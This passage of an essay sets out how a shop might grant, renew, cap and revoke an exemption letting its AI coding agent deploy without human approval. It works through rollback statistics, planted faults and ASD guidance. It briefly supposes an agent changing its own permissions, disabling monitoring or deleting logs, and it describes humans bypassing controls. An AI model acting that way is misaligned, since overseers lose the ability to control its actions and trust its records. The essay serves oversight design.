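Software can enforce the expiry date instead, as Microsoft's cloud service does. The shop could give its agent a digital key that lets it deploy without approval until noon on 31 March. The deployment system would also have to check the exemption before every deployment. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision if software checks permissions only at startup. Neither the agent nor the search team should be able to change the date.

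When software enforces an expiry date, an exemption can't continue by default, but managers can still renew it repeatedly. Congress limits some hazardous-materials waivers to two years but allows extensions. The agency responsible told Nielson that it received more than 1,800 waiver requests a year, almost half of them for renewals. Many of those renewals may be justified, and some may mean that the rule is wrong.

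The shop's limit of one renewal would force the search team to decide, after 60 days at most, whether to return to approvals or propose a permanent change to the rule. Without some limit, nobody has to make that decision, though there is no evidence that one renewal is better than two.

The ceiling limits the share of the whole shop's deployments that can be exempt, rather than the number of exemptions, because exemptions differ so much in size. If the shop makes 600 deployments a day, a 5% ceiling allows 30 exempt deployments, and the search agent uses 20 of them. Another team that wants to exempt 15 a day would have to wait, reduce its request or persuade operations to end the search exemption. Managers would therefore have to compare exemptions instead of approving each on its own.

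The shop can choose the ceiling by calculating how much protection it would lose. If approval catches 95% of bad deployments, exempting a random 5% of deployments without compensating measures would nearly double the share of bad ones that get through. Good compensating measures would keep the increase smaller. The shop could also lower the ceiling each year, as the cap on methyl bromide fell in most years, because managers may otherwise treat the unused part as an allowance to use up.

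### Reviewing a renewal request

On 22 March the search team applies for a renewal:

> The search team asks to renew the exemption until 30 April. The agent has made 300 deployments without an incident, and returning to approvals would slow the team down. On 1 April the team will switch the agent to a newer model, which should make fewer mistakes.

The head of operations replies on 25 March:

> Operations refuses the renewal. The redesign will finish by 31 March, so the reason for the exemption will no longer apply. Engineers have read only 60 of the 300 deployments, and the log contains four rollbacks that the request omits. The new model has no track record on this task. In April the security team will also pause its scan of the search page, so changes would skip two checks. The search team may propose a permanent rule for changes to wording and images, which made up 180 of the 300 deployments.

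Three hundred deployments without an incident are limited evidence of safety here, because an engineer read only 60 of them. By the rule of three, finding no faults in 60 deployments can't rule out a fault rate of almost 5%, which would mean about 15 faulty deployments in the next 300. The software monitored all 300 for errors, but this would only have revealed faults that cause errors quickly.

To rule out a 1% fault rate, engineers would have had to read 299 of the 300 deployments and find nothing wrong. That would have taken about as much work as approving them. So a team can rarely prove from one month's record that its exemption is safe. Planting more faults would measure the protection with less work, because the shop would not have to wait for the agent to make mistakes.

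The four rollbacks show that the automatic safeguard worked, but also that at least 1.3% of the agent's deployments had noticeable faults. Operations needs the rollback rate under human approval to tell whether that rate is unusually high.

The old model's record cannot establish that the newer model is better, though it may well be. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing an agent's independence in steps and evaluating it again when its model, tools or access change. The shop could keep human approval for the new model's first 100 deployments and count how many the engineers reject. This would provide evidence about the new model without another exemption. The deployment system should also record the model version for each deployment, in case the supplier changes it without telling the team.

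The search team had a good reason for its exemption, and the security team may have one for pausing its scan, but someone still has to consider the two together. That person needs a record of every check the agent skips.

Offering a permanent rule applies ACUS's advice to a company. If changes to wording and images rarely need an engineer, the search team should not have to request the same exemption for every redesign. Operations would still need to check those 180 deployments before adopting the rule, because a change of wording can introduce a wrong price or a false safety claim.

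### Revoking it

The shop should decide in advance what would end the exemption early. Shuttle managers kept redefining acceptable O-ring damage after seeing the latest damage, and a search team with a deadline would be tempted to do the same. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. People can then investigate with the normal safeguard back in force. During OpenAI's cyber tests, by contrast, staff investigated an alert while the tests continued.

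A trigger for suspending an exemption must detect problems without interrupting normal work too often. Suppose 1% of the shop's deployments normally end in a rollback, and the rollbacks are independent. With 20 deployments a day, three or more rollbacks would occur by chance on about one day in 1,000. If the rollback rate rose to 10%, a trigger set at three rollbacks a day would have a 32% chance of firing each day and an 86% chance of firing within a working week. A trigger set at one rollback a day would detect the change sooner, but it would also suspend the exemption on about 18% of normal days, and the team would probably soon ask to have it removed.

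The shop should suspend the exemption the first time the agent tries to change its own permissions or switch off monitoring, because the shop can then no longer rely on the other triggers. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organizations to deny agents write access to logs and to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Otherwise the agent could remove the evidence needed to revoke its exemption.

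Revoking the exemption also requires that the safeguard still works. After a month without approvals, the engineers may have taken on other work, or a software update may have broken the approval step. The team can test this by turning approval back on for an hour and checking that a deployment waits for an engineer. It should also practise restoring an earlier version of the search page. The exemption should cover only actions that restoring old code can undo.

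The exemption ends on its expiry date even if a renewal request is pending, whereas Europe's exemption for lead solder stays in force while a request is pending. Operations could still approve the renewal, but a delay would leave the search team without the exemption. If a request arrives on time, operations therefore has to answer it before the exemption ends.

### Objections to strict terms

In an emergency, a company may not have time for these steps. If attackers exploit a flaw in the shop's search page on a Saturday night, the shop needs an engineer to approve one fix, which does not require an exemption. If the agent has to deploy fixes faster than anyone can read them, two managers on call could exempt it for 24 hours and record their reasons on the next working day. Any longer exemption would have to go through the normal process. Operations should count these emergency grants because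 they can become routine, as happened when hospital staff frequently used their exceptional access to records.

Reviews also take time. If an engineer takes ten minutes to approve a deployment, approving 20 a day takes about 73 hours over a month of 22 working days. Under the exemption, reading four a day takes about 15 hours. Even if the request, the planted faults and the review take another ten hours, the exemption saves 48 hours. For an agent that makes only two deployments a week, approvals take less than two hours a month, so the exemption would take more time than it saved.

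Larger processes can be much slower. The mine-safety agency takes about nine months on average to decide a petition, including a field investigation. But its officials told Nielson that they receive few petitions partly because many of their standards specify a result rather than a method. A company could do the same by requiring "a check that catches at least 90% of planted faults" instead of "approval by an engineer". Teams could then use a better method without asking for an exemption.

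Safe work can suffer when an exemption lapses. For the search team the loss is small, because the agent can still deploy code with approval. The exemption should let a deployment already under way finish or return to the old version, since stopping halfway could break the page. A fixed end date makes little sense for some exemptions. The mine-safety agency usually sets no time limit on its modifications, because many involve physical changes to a mine. A company with a similarly lasting need should use a variance with regular checks.

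Strict terms may also lead people to avoid controls in less visible ways than requesting an exemption. Even a careful process can go unused. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau created a programme to let companies test new ways of informing customers, but nobody had applied by the time of Nielson's study. Officials did not know why, but Nielson suggests that the work of preparing a proposal or the public scrutiny may have put companies off. The lack of applications does not show that companies broke the rules instead. However, US agencies did have other ways to avoid AI safeguards, including reclassification.

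The shop can reduce the temptation by keeping the form to one page and answering quickly. It can also search for hidden exemptions by comparing its deployment log with its list of exemptions. If a deployment has neither an engineer's approval nor a valid exemption, someone has bypassed the rule. Anyone who wants to relabel a deployment so that it no longer needs approval should have to persuade the same head of operations.

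Comparing the records would not catch an engineer who approves every deployment without reading it, because those approvals would look normal in the log. The agent would in effect be exempt from review. Planting faults among ordinary deployments would help reveal this, and the shop should do it whether or not an exemption is in force.
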